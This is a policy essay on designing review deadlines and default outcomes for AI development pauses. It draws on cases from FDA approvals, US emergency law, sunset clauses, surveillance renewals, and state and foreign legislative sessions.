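Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard examined the deadlines' effect on safety in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. Using approval times going back to 1950, they found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks just before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of a company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind.

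Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The comparison could also be misleading if reviewers take longest over the most doubtful drugs, which would have more problems even if no one rushed. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer to review.

FDA officials replied in the journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data but maintained their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and three other coauthors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their data on the agency's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

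In a 2021 study, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that drug approvals in several countries rise in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays, and that the drugs approved at those times cause more hospitalizations and deaths. This is more direct evidence against the objection about doubtful drugs. There is no obvious reason why such drugs would reach a decision just before a holiday, so rushing is the more likely explanation.

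None of this proves that the FDA would do better without deadlines, because patients benefit from getting good drugs sooner. A reviewer deciding whether to loosen a limit on AI development would face the same pressure, with companies waiting to train and perhaps only weeks to judge the evidence. The FDA can extend a deadline by three months if a company submits major new material late in the review. A similar rule for AI reviews, with a fixed maximum extension and published reasons for extending, would reduce the incentive to approve a model on the last day.

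Shorter intervals mean more deadlines, and rushing can cancel out the benefit of frequent reviews. In the invented example, suppose each quarterly review misses half of the harmful changes. A harmful change then continues for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and the total yearly cost doubles to $16 million. Careful reviews every six months that each cost twice as much and missed nothing would bring the total to $12 million.

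## What should happen if a review date passes without a decision?

Reviewers facing a deadline may rush, deadlock or never meet. If they reach no decision, the default rule determines the outcome. The default also matters when all of them vote, because it determines which side needs enough votes to get its way.

### Who has to win the vote?

A hypothetical legislature has one chamber of 100 members, all of whom vote. A bill needs 51 votes to pass and 67 to override a presidential veto. Fifty-five members want to keep a pause on large training runs, and the president wants to end it.

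If the pause lapses by default, the 55 members who support it pass an extension, the president vetoes it, and companies resume training. If the pause continues by default, its opponents need 51 votes to end it and have only 45, so it stays in place. The members and the president hold the same opinions in both cases, so the different outcomes result from the default.

| President's position | Supporters needed if the pause lapses by default | Supporters needed if it continues by default |
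|---|---|---|
| Favors the pause | 51 | 34 |
| Opposes the pause | 67 | 50 |

The default gives one side a 17-vote advantage, whoever is president. The advantage is larger in a real Congress, which has two chambers and a Senate where 41 members can usually block a bill.

The default outcome of a missed deadline matters most in a body that needs unanimity. Until December 2025, the European Union's freeze on Russian central bank assets expired every six months unless every member government agreed to renew it, so Hungary could have released the money by refusing. That month, despite Hungary's opposition, the other governments froze the assets indefinitely under an emergency clause that requires only a qualified majority. Hungary could no longer end the freeze by itself.

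### Which mistake costs more?

A drafter choosing between the two defaults has to compare two errors. Let *p* be the chance that a pause is still needed when the reviewers fail to decide. Let *L* be the loss from lifting a pause that was still needed, and *C* the cost of keeping one that was not. A lapse has an expected cost of *pL*, and a continuation has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Continuing is better when

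*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If lifting the pause wrongly is nine times as bad as keeping it wrongly, keeping the pause is the better default whenever the probability that it is still warranted exceeds 10 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, that probability has to exceed 50 percent.

Much of the disagreement over AI pauses concerns *L* and *C*. People who fear losing control of AI point out that a government can lift a needless pause next month but cannot recover stolen weights or an escaped model. People who worry more about China think a lost lead could be just as hard to recover. The formula covers only one missed decision. If reviewers deadlock every time, *C* keeps growing, as it has for the whaling countries since 1990.

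### A ban that waits for a new department

Measures in two bills in the US Congress would continue by default. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI development. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

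*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a pause that would last until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary gives the regulator no deadline and includes no fallback if the regulator never finishes this work. In that case the pause would continue, and its opponents would have to pass a new law to end it.

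Before the pause could end, Congress would have to fund the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, the Senate would have to confirm someone to run it, and its staff would have to write the rules. A failure at any step would prolong the pause.

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, AI companies would need the new department to open, so they would have a reason to lobby for a quick confirmation. Anyone who wanted AI development to stop for good would gain from delay. This would reverse the usual politics of a new agency. In 2011, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any director of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until Congress changed its structure. The Senate did not confirm one until July 2013. The bureau couldn't use some of its powers until it had a director, so obstruction helped the companies that disliked it.

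The default keeps the pause in place if the department doesn't act, but a president who disliked the pause could still end it by having the department, which would be part of the cabinet, issue weak rules quickly. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would decide how strict those checks were.

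The end of the pause might change little for the strongest models. The bill separately prohibits any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw models that frontier companies already have. The sponsors' press release supports that reading. In the version reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they warn that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, companies would still need Congress to act before they could use their best models, even if the department finished its work on time.

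Casar has since suggested a shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement. It would also need a default rule, especially if it lasted until people had better control of AI, because they may never agree on when that has happened.

### A moratorium that waits for Congress

The second bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would forbid companies to build or upgrade AI data centers. It would apply to any site used for AI at scale, and to some other sites that draw more than 20 megawatts. Companies could keep using their existing data centers, including to train models.

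The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that ensure a long list of results, including that the government reviews AI products before release, that workers share in the gains, and that new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

The second requirement is to draft the statute clearly enough that everyone can read it and see whether the moratorium is over. Otherwise, companies and regulators would argue in court about whether a law "ensures" that a data center does no harm to the environment.

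If Congress never legislates, the moratorium lasts forever. A majority of the House could keep it in force by declining to act, and so could 41 senators or a president with enough support to sustain a veto. The list of aims would not be binding, however, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing its laws. A future majority could end the moratorium with a one-sentence law that does nothing to protect workers. Supporters can therefore use the list to decide what to demand in return for their votes, and they have bargaining power because the moratorium continues by default.

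The bill also requires the Secretary of Energy to report to Congress every quarter on each data center, including its water use, noise, emissions and wages. The reports need not cover what AI models can do or whether they have become safer, although the bill's stated purpose is to protect the public from AI. Congress would not have to respond to the reports.

A third bill has the opposite default. According to LegisTrack's summary, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a federal program to test advanced AI; the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, according to the copy of the text on Congress.wiki. Congress would then have about six years to act on the recommendation before the program expired.

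None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will expire. Sanders plans to revive the superintelligence bill in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto the bill.

### American emergencies and the vote nobody held

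Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, each chamber of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each national emergency. President Carter declared one over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. By early 2019, 78 of these deadlines had passed for that emergency alone, and neither chamber had ever voted on ending any emergency under the act.

Missing the deadlines had no consequence. In *Beacon Products v. Reagan*, a case about the US embargo on Nicaragua, a company argued that the emergency behind the embargo had lapsed because Congress had not considered it in time. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1987. It read the act as giving Congress a chance to end an emergency, but not as ending one automatically if Congress did nothing.

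By then it had also become much harder to end an emergency. The original act let Congress end one by simple majorities in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not use these "legislative vetoes", because a measure with legal force has to go to the president. Congress amended the emergencies law in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

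The difference decided the first real test, in early 2019, when the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Those votes would have been enough under the 1976 rule. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell well short of two-thirds. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution.

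Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Presidents have renewed the Iran emergency this way for more than four decades. The time limit is a weak check because the president both renews the powers and uses them. An AI pause that its own regulator could renew by notice would have the same weakness.

*Chadha* also bars Congress from giving itself the power to end or extend an AI pause by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress can enact a pause that lapses unless a new law extends it, or one that continues unless a new law ends it, but the president could veto that new law in either case.

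### Britain's two-layer rule

The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 after only a few days of debate, and included both kinds of clause. Most of the temporary powers would expire after two years. Until then, ministers had to arrange a House of Commons vote every six months, as far as practicable, on whether the powers should "not yet expire". If the Commons voted no, ministers had 21 days to end them.

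The Commons voted to keep the powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and agreed to keep them without a recorded vote in October 2021. Members complained that the first debate lasted only 90 minutes and that they had to accept or reject the whole package. Rejecting it would not have ended the lockdowns, which were imposed mainly under a 1984 public health law.

The expiry date had more effect. Ministers dropped some powers early, most of the rest lapsed in March 2022, and the government extended only a few, for up to six months. The government had a large majority and could have asked Parliament for a new act, but by then it no longer wanted most of the powers. The case shows that a sunset clause can remove rules nobody still needs, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a powerful group wants to keep the rules.

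### Surveillance on short extensions

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a better test of that. It lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date and has renewed it several times, often late.

When the power was due to expire at the end of 2017, Congress extended it by less than three weeks and then renewed it for about six years. At the end of 2023, Congress extended it again, to April 2024. The House then voted on an amendment to require a warrant for searching the collected data for Americans' messages. The amendment failed on a 212 to 212 tie, so the existing practice continued. To win over critics in the majority party, House leaders cut the length of the renewal from five years to two, which set the next expiry date at April 20, 2026.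 Congress had not agreed on a longer renewal by then, so it extended the power by ten days, to April 30.

The deadlines gave critics some influence, since the 2024 renewal added new limits on searches and a shorter term. But they did not force Congress to settle the main dispute on time. They were also less of a threat than they seemed, because the surveillance court approves the program for up to a year at a time, and an existing approval legally remains in force until its own end date, even if the power expires first. Officials could have continued most of the collection for months after a lapse.

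Congress sometimes lets surveillance powers expire. A power covering business records lapsed in March 2020, a few days after the House passed a renewal. The Senate passed a different version in May, Trump then threatened a veto, and Congress never restored the power. Most members of both chambers had voted for some form of renewal, but they could not agree on a version.

An AI pause that lapsed by default could end the same way, with a majority in favor of continuing it but no majority for any particular version. Companies would also struggle to plan around a series of ten-day extensions, because preparing a large training run takes much longer.

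### A trade moratorium tied to a meeting

In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads. They have usually extended this moratorium from one ministerial conference to the next. The WTO decides by consensus, so any member can block an extension. India, South Africa and others have objected that the moratorium costs developing countries revenue.

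Tying an expiry to a meeting causes trouble when the meeting is postponed. In late 2019, members extended the moratorium until their next conference, planned for June 2020. The pandemic delayed the conference, and therefore the moratorium's expiry, by two years. In response, members added a backup date in 2022, and in 2024 they agreed that the moratorium would expire at the next conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first.

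The ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026 and could not agree on an extension, so the moratorium lapsed. The immediate effect was smaller than it would have been in 1998, because many countries have since promised in separate trade agreements not to charge such duties.

An international AI pause that needed every member's consent to continue could end the same way at its first difficult conference. Separate promises between pairs of countries would reduce the damage, as they did in trade, but they would help less with AI because one large country resuming development could restart a race.

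### Do expiry dates improve scrutiny?

Legal scholars disagree about sunset clauses, partly because they study different kinds of law. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) defends them as a response to uncertainty, since legislators facing a new risk can act on what they know and decide again when they have better information. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) makes a similar case for using them in laws about new technologies, provided someone evaluates the law before it expires.

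In *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov found that Israel's temporary laws mostly fell short of the ideal of learning from experience. In a 2010 article, John Finn was similarly pessimistic about anti-terrorism laws, because legislatures tended to renew them without much serious deliberation.

Expiry dates also create opportunities for lobbying. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of temporary tax provisions, Rebecca Kysar argues that legislators can collect support from the same interest groups each time a provision comes up for renewal. AI companies would have an even larger stake in whether a pause expired.

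Opponents can also block a renewal to win concessions on an unrelated issue. Texas abolishes many of its state agencies on a set date unless the legislature renews them. In 2017 legislators let the renewal of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, stall during a fight over other bills, including one on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Almost nobody wanted to close the board, but the governor had to call a special session to save it.

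Most of this research consists of case studies, and nobody can observe how the same law would have fared without an expiry date. Gersen's argument seems right for AI in principle, because the facts change so fast. The British and American cases suggest that an expiry date alone will not produce the information. The law also has to require an evaluation, with results available before the vote.

### Designs between lapsing and continuing

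One compromise between an immediate lapse and an indefinite continuation is a short automatic extension, such as 60 days, after which the pause lapses. This gives reviewers time to finish if they are close to agreement or waiting for a test result. But repeated extensions could keep a pause in place indefinitely. MIRI's draft treaty would let its director reissue a 30-day emergency change indefinitely, and Italian governments used to reissue their 60-day decree-laws in much the same way. The law should therefore limit the number of extensions and bar anyone from reissuing an expired pause without new evidence.

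Another option is to tighten the limit if nobody decides. Companies and their allies would then want a decision as much as supporters of the pause do. The US Congress tried something similar in 2011. It gave a 12-member committee until late November to agree on at least $1.2 trillion in budget savings. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would hit both defense and domestic programs, so that neither party would want them. The committee failed anyway, and the cuts began in March 2013. Such a threat may not produce an agreement, so drafters should choose a penalty they would be willing to see take effect.

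Leaving a compute limit unchanged loosens the rule as algorithms improve, so some tightening is not a penalty. MIRI's estimate implies a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP within a year to stay equally strict. Only a larger cut would put extra pressure on companies.

The law can also require a vote. The National Emergencies Act includes a fast procedure meant to keep committees from blocking a resolution, with deadlines counted in calendar days. To avoid a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico, the House majority passed a rule in March 2025 that no day for the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for this purpose, so the deadline never arrived. A legislature can usually change its own procedures, so a compulsory vote is reliable only if skipping it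 has consequences. For example, a law could suspend the regulator's power to grant exemptions until the vote took place.

The law could also let experts set the default. The United States has closed military bases in five rounds since 1988, each based on a list drawn up by an independent commission. The list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it. Congress never blocked a list, although individual members fought hard for their own bases. An AI law could put a review board's recommendation into effect after 45 days unless the legislature rejected it. This would produce a deliberate decision even if the legislature did not act, but it would move the political fight to the choice of board members. It would also fail if the board deadlocked, so the law would still need one of the other defaults as a backup.

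If a pause does have to lapse, the limit can rise in steps by default, which also limits the compute overhang. For example, if a halt on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP reached its final date without a decision, the law could raise the limit by 40 percent each quarter, to about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP after a year. Supporters of the pause would then have several more chances to win a vote before the limit stopped constraining developers, and each new generation of models would give both sides more evidence.

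## How do legislatures deal with events between regular sessions?

A default rule does not help if a crisis comes months before the review date. Legislatures have long had this problem, because most meet for only part of the year and a war, flood or epidemic can start at any time. They have tried meeting more often, calling extra sessions, leaving a small committee on duty and letting the government act alone for a limited time. Their experience matters most for AI pauses that only a new law can change, such as the data center moratorium Sanders proposed.

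### Regular and special sessions

A constitution or statute fixes the starting date of a regular session. A special session is an extra meeting that somebody calls for a particular purpose, often with a limited agenda. Americans have changed their minds twice about how often state legislatures should hold regular sessions:

| Year | States with yearly sessions | All states |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 21 | 24 |
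| 1900 | 6 | 45 |
| 1940 | 4 | 48 |
| 1960 | 19 | 50 |
| Mid-1970s | 41 | 50 |
| 2026 | 46 | 50 |

Kramer (2025), who writes for the government-affairs firm MultiState, attributes the move away from yearly sessions to a reaction against corrupt legislatures. Reformers hoped that lawmakers who met less often would pass fewer laws. Yearly sessions returned when policy began to change faster and legislatures hired more staff.

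Meeting every second year caused two problems in Wisconsin, according to *Extraordinary Sessions of the Wisconsin Legislature* (Kasper 2025). Lawmakers had to set two years of spending from revenue estimates made at the start, and they could not override a veto that the governor issued after they had gone home. *Legislative Sessions*, by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), collects the general arguments for each schedule. Yearly meetings make it easier to supervise agencies and respond to new federal laws. But members and study commissions never have enough time to examine proposals during a session, and a long gap gives them more.

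Adding meetings has not always worked as planned. Montana held a single "annual" session before voters returned to the old schedule in 1974, according to the Montana Legislature's *Annual Sessions history*. In 2010, Oregon voters approved a short session in even-numbered years, meant for budget fixes and other urgent business. The political scientist Jim Moore said in Northwest News Network's *Annual Sessions* (2014) that it had become just like any other session. An extra AI review meant for urgent problems could likewise fill up with routine business unless its rules limited the agenda.

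### Who can call a special session?

As of 2026, Ballotpedia's *State legislative special sessions* lists 37 states where either the governor or the legislature can call a special session, and 13 where only the governor can. The number of legislatures with this power is rising slowly. Utah's gained it in 2018 and Idaho's in 2022, though Arkansas voters rejected a similar amendment that year by 61 to 39 percent.

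| Who can call a session, besides the governor | Examples |
|---|---|
| Legislative leaders alone | Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Ohio |
| A majority of each chamber | Louisiana, Maryland, Wyoming |
| Three-fifths of each chamber | Georgia, Idaho |
| Two-thirds of each chamber | Arizona, Colorado, Nevada |
| Three-quarters of each chamber | Missouri |
| Nobody | California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas |

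Where legislators need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to call a special session, a governor's allies can block one if they hold more than a third of either chamber. But the power to call a session can be useful when members agree. Utah's lawmakers used theirs to meet in four special sessions during the first year of the pandemic, according to NCSL (2022).

A legislature that can call itself into session can also misuse that power. In December 2018, weeks after Wisconsin's Republican governor lost reelection, the Republican majority convened an extraordinary session and passed laws limiting the powers of the incoming Democratic governor. The state's supreme court later upheld the legislature's right to hold the session.

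Who sets the agenda for a special session matters as much as who can call one. Wisconsin's governor defines the session's purpose, and lawmakers can act only on bills that fit it (Schmidt, *Special Sessions of the Legislature*, 2026). Oregon's governor also states a purpose, but lawmakers may take up other matters (Oregon Legislature, *Background Brief Special Session 2020*, 2020).

Calling a special session does not guarantee a decision. When Wisconsin's governor called one on gun control in November 2019, the leaders of both chambers opened and closed it within minutes, without debate.

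A special session has already delayed one AI law. In August 2025 Colorado's governor called lawmakers back mainly to close a budget gap, but also put the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination on the agenda. The session lasted less than a week, and lawmakers could not agree on how to rewrite the law, so they postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A session that short is better suited to a yes-or-no decision than to redesigning a law.

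### Texas, where the governor controls the call

Texas has one of the most restrictive systems. Its legislature meets in regular session every two years for at most 140 days (Ballotpedia, *Article 3, Sections 1-43, Texas Constitution*). The last regular session ended on June 2, 2025, and the next begins on January 12, 2027. A capability that doubled every five months would grow about 15-fold in those 19 months.

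In Texas, only the governor can call a special session. The governor must state its purpose, lawmakers may legislate only on that subject and any others the governor adds, and the session can last no more than 30 days (Texas Legal Guide, *Article IV, Section 8 of the Texas Constitution*). However, the governor can call any number of special sessions, one straight after another. The Texas Politics Project's *Special Sessions of the Texas Legislature, 1877-2003* found that governors had called them after seven in ten regular sessions.

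The system had its hardest test in 2020, when Governor Greg Abbott declared a disaster over COVID-19 on March 13. Under the disaster section of the *Texas Government Code* (Public.Law), a declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it, and the legislature can end it at any time by passing a law. But the legislature was not due to meet until January 2021, and Abbott resisted calls to bring it back sooner. By the time it met, more than 29,000 Texans had died of the disease. *Lege in the Time of Coronavirus* (Miller, 2021) reported that the Texas legislature was one of only three state legislatures that had not convened since March 2020.

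Abbott meanwhile renewed the declaration every month. The declaration gave his executive orders the force of law and let him suspend regulatory statutes and move money between agencies without asking lawmakers, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). He used these powers to close bars and require masks, and later to forbid cities and counties from doing the same.

When lawmakers finally met, both chambers wanted to limit such powers but disagreed about how. The Senate's plan would have required the governor to call a special session to extend a large emergency beyond 30 days. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021) describes one trigger for this requirement as a declaration that affected half the state's population. The House preferred a plan limited to pandemics, with an oversight committee that could end some declarations itself. Negotiators ran out of time on the last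 Saturday in May, as The Texas Tribune (2021) reported, and the governor kept his powers.

The declaration lasted more than three years. By May 2023, Abbott said he was renewing it to keep his ban on local mask and vaccine mandates in force until lawmakers passed their own ban, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Renews COVID-19 Disaster Declaration In May 2023* (2023). He let it expire that June, after signing a law that banned local mandates related to the pandemic.

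Randall Erben, a law professor who had worked for Abbott, told The Texas Tribune that the Republican majority generally agreed with what the governor had done, so the calendar was not the only cause. Even if the legislature had been able to call itself into session in 2020, it might well have left the declaration alone. But lawmakers would have had to debate the declaration in public, and they could have attached conditions.

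Like the National Emergencies Act, the Texas disaster law lets the person who uses the powers renew them. Texas has a stricter rule for a "public health disaster", which the state's health commissioner declares. The declaration expires after 30 days unless the legislature renews it or a legislative oversight board approves a renewal (Public.Law's *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 81.0813*). In California, the governor's special wartime powers end if the governor has not called the legislature into session within 30 days, according to NCSL. An AI law could copy this by ending any emergency change to a limit unless the official who made it calls a review within a month.

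### A data center moratorium between sessions

In August 2026 Abbott stopped new data centers from connecting to the Texas power grid until the state had audited them. This is the closest the state's system has come to an AI pause. Companies had asked for about 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests were for data centers.

Critics in both parties wanted a special session, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026). Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner, called the governor's directive "all hat and no cattle" without a law behind it. The agencies responsible for the audit asked lawmakers for more authority. Beth Garza, a former grid watchdog, doubted that the state could enforce the directive under existing law.

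The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that a law passed in Texas's next regular session would take nearly a year to have any effect. It may take longer, because the 2027 session can run until May 31 and Texas laws normally take effect about three months after a session ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to start them sooner. Lawmakers have already filed bills to restrict data centers, according to The Post Newspaper's *Bill filing begins for 2027 legislative session* (2026).

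If the agencies enforcing an AI pause imposed by executive order lacked the power to inspect or fine companies, nobody could give them that power until the legislature met.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. The next day, Republican lawmaker Brian Harrison asked him to call a special session to limit emergency powers before Hinojosa takes office on January 19. International Business Times UK's *Greg Abbott Loses Texas, Republican Wants His Powers Curbed* notes that the plan depends entirely on Abbott, who relied heavily on those powers. He renewed a disaster declaration for the Mexican border as recently as September 2026, more than five years after first issuing it, according to La Nación's *Republicanos proponen limitar permisos de emergencia en Texas*.

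### What the 2025 walkout revealed

A governor can summon lawmakers but cannot easily make them attend. The Texas House can do business only when two-thirds of its 150 members, or 100, are present (a quorum), so any 51 members can stop it by staying away.

In June 2025 Texas Governor Greg Abbott called a special session for July 21 to reconsider six bills he had vetoed. *Gov. Greg Abbott orders special legislative session after vetoing 26 bills* (Betts, 2025) noted that a new map of congressional districts was not yet on the agenda. Abbott could add items whenever he liked. After floods in central Texas on July 4 killed at least 137 people, he added both flood relief and the new map, which Republicans expected would win them five more seats in Congress.

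More than 50 Democrats left Texas in early August to block the redistricting map. The House could not conduct business without them, so it also could not act on flood bills that the Senate had passed. State leaders threatened the absent members with fines and issued civil warrants for their arrest, according to *Gov. Greg Abbott resets Texas redistricting fight with second special session* (Harper and Jankowski, 2025). On August 15 only 95 members appeared, and the leaders ended the special session early.

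Abbott called a second special session to begin less than two hours later, with almost the same agenda (KVIA's *Abbott calls second special session as first round ends* (2025)). That day 97 members attended, still three short of a quorum. The Democrats returned the following Monday, and the House passed the map two days later. Lawmakers also passed the flood measures before the session ended in early September, two months after the disaster.

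Republicans blamed the delay to flood relief on the walkout, and Democrats blamed it on the governor's decision to pursue the map at the same session. Putting an urgent and widely supported matter on the same agenda as a bitter dispute gave opponents of one a reason to block both. An emergency AI review should cover the incident that prompted it and leave out unrelated disputes, such as one over chip exports.

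The walkout delayed the map by about two weeks. Democrats had held out for longer in 2021 to stop a voting law, but it passed because Abbott kept calling new sessions. A minority that can block a quorum can delay a decision and draw attention to it, but it usually loses to someone who can call meetings without limit. If the interim measure has an expiry date, however, a two-week delay may be enough for the minority to succeed.

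The size of the quorum was decisive, because the 88 Republicans could have met without any Democrats if Texas had required only a simple majority. A review board of six with a two-thirds quorum needs four members present, so three could stop it from meeting by staying away. If the pause ends by default when the board doesn't act, three opponents of the pause would have as much power to end it as a majority.

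### Who keeps working when lawmakers go home?

Between sessions, the leaders of each chamber of the Texas legislature give committees a list of subjects to study, and the committees hold hearings and write reports for the next session. The Las Vegas Sun's *Pause on the laws* describes similar committee work in Nevada, where the legislature also meets every second year. These interim committees can collect evidence and draft bills but cannot pass them.

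The Legislative Budget Board has more power. It consists of ten senior lawmakers, with the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House as joint chairs, and has a permanent staff who estimate what bills would cost. Between sessions, the ordinary budget rules let the board and the governor move money already approved by the legislature from one agency or purpose to another, but only if both agree. Officials can use this arrangement to respond to a shortfall in weeks, but not to create a new tax or crime.

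A permanent staff is useful only while it is funded. After Democrats walked out at the end of the 2021 regular session, Texas Governor Greg Abbott vetoed the legislature's budget for the next two years, including the money for its support agencies. The Texas Tribune's *The noisiest branch of Texas government goes into overtime* (2021) warned that without the experts at the Texas Legislative Council, members would have to write their own bills or let lobbyists do it. State leaders found emergency money to cover September, and lawmakers restored the rest in a special session. An AI review office would face the same pressure if the government it was supposed to check could stop its funding.

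In Arkansas, a council of lawmakers reviews the governor's emergency orders, which are renewed unless the council votes to deny them. This lets lawmakers object without calling back the whole legislature.

The Texas constitution names a substitute for the legislature if lawmakers fail to redraw state legislative districts in their first regular session after a census is published. A board of five senior officials must meet within 90 days of the session's end. It then has 60 days to draw the maps, and the Texas Supreme Court can order it to do so. The board drew the maps in 2001 after lawmakers failed to.

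An AI law could likewise assign a missed review to a substitute body, with a new deadline that a court could enforce. This approach suits redistricting because the task is narrow and it is clear what a finished map looks like. It would suit a decision about a single compute limit better than a decision about whether AI is safe.

### Committees that sit for parliament

Spain and Mexico keep a small part of parliament on duty during every recess. Spain's parliament has two ordinary sessions a year, from September to December and from February to June. Each chamber has a Permanent Deputation of at least 21 members, with parties represented according to their strength in the chamber. The Permanent Deputation can call an extraordinary session with a fixed agenda, as can the government or an absolute majority of either chamber.

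When parliament is dissolved for an election, the lower house's committee can also approve the government's decree-laws and extend a state of emergency. In April 2019, weeks before an election, it approved several decree-laws, including one that lengthened paternity leave. Critics objected that a few dozen members were making lasting policy on behalf of a dissolved parliament.

Lawmakers who are able to meet may still not use their power. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Spain's lower house voted on each extension of the state of alarm, about two weeks at a time. In October 2020 the government declared another state of alarm, and the house extended it by six months in a single vote. The Constitutional Court ruled that extension unconstitutional a year later, objecting that the house had given up its regular control over measures it could not yet know. A legislature that approved a long AI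 pause in one vote would be making a similar mistake if it gave up the right to reconsider.

Mexico's Permanent Commission has 19 deputies and 18 senators. It receives bills and sends them to committees, and can call an extraordinary session if two-thirds of the members present agree, a threshold that is hard for the opposition to reach. In spring 2023, Mexico's freedom of information institute could not hold formal meetings because it had only four commissioners and needed five. The Senate had not filled the vacancies before its recess. Opposition members repeatedly asked the commission for an extraordinary session to fill them, but the governing party and its allies voted against it. The institute's board did not meet again until August, when the Supreme Court let it proceed with four commissioners.

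This case may be more relevant to AI than any walkout. A government that wants to stop a review board can leave seats empty until the board lacks a quorum, without openly abolishing it. To prevent this, the law could let members stay until their successors take office, or base the quorum on the number of filled seats.

### Recall of the British House of Commons

In Britain, ordinary members cannot call the House of Commons back from a recess. Under its standing orders, ministers must tell the Speaker that the public interest requires an earlier meeting, and the Speaker then decides whether to agree. In the House of Lords, the Lord Speaker must consult the government but does not need a request from it.

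A legislature can return from recess very quickly. On Friday, April 11, 2025, the British government asked for both houses of Parliament to return from their Easter break because the owner of the Scunthorpe steelworks seemed about to let its blast furnaces go cold. They met on Saturday and passed a law that day giving ministers power to keep the plant running. Some members asked for an expiry date because they had so little time to examine the bill, but the government refused, although the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament also passed in a hurry, had included one.

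The government decides whether to recall the Commons, but it can still lose the vote. In August 2013 David Cameron recalled the Commons to seek support for military action in Syria, and members rejected his motion by 285 to 272. Britain did not join any strikes that year.

Ministers may refuse to recall a parliament that might criticize them. In 2002, when Tony Blair was slow to call a debate on Iraq, the Labour member Graham Allen began organizing an unofficial meeting of members elsewhere in London. Blair then agreed to a recall in September. In 2007 the next government proposed letting the Speaker consider a recall request from a majority of members, but the Commons never adopted the change. Public pressure may be enough to get a debate on a war, but it is less likely to get one on a technical warning about an AI model, especially if the warning is secret.

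### Italian decree-laws

Italy's constitution lets the government legislate immediately by decree in "extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency". The government must present the decree to parliament the same day, and the two chambers must meet within five days, even if they have been dissolved. The decree loses its effect from the beginning unless parliament converts it into an ordinary law within 60 days.

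In principle, this design suits emergencies well, because the government can act at once but cannot avoid parliament. But governments got around the deadline by reissuing expiring decrees with much the same text, which started a new 60 days and kept some decrees in force for years. Between 1994 and 1996, governments issued more than 700 decree-laws, and parliament converted fewer than one in five.

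In October 1996 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government could no longer reissue an unconverted decree unless its content was substantially different or there were new reasons for urgency. The number of decrees quickly fell to a few a month.

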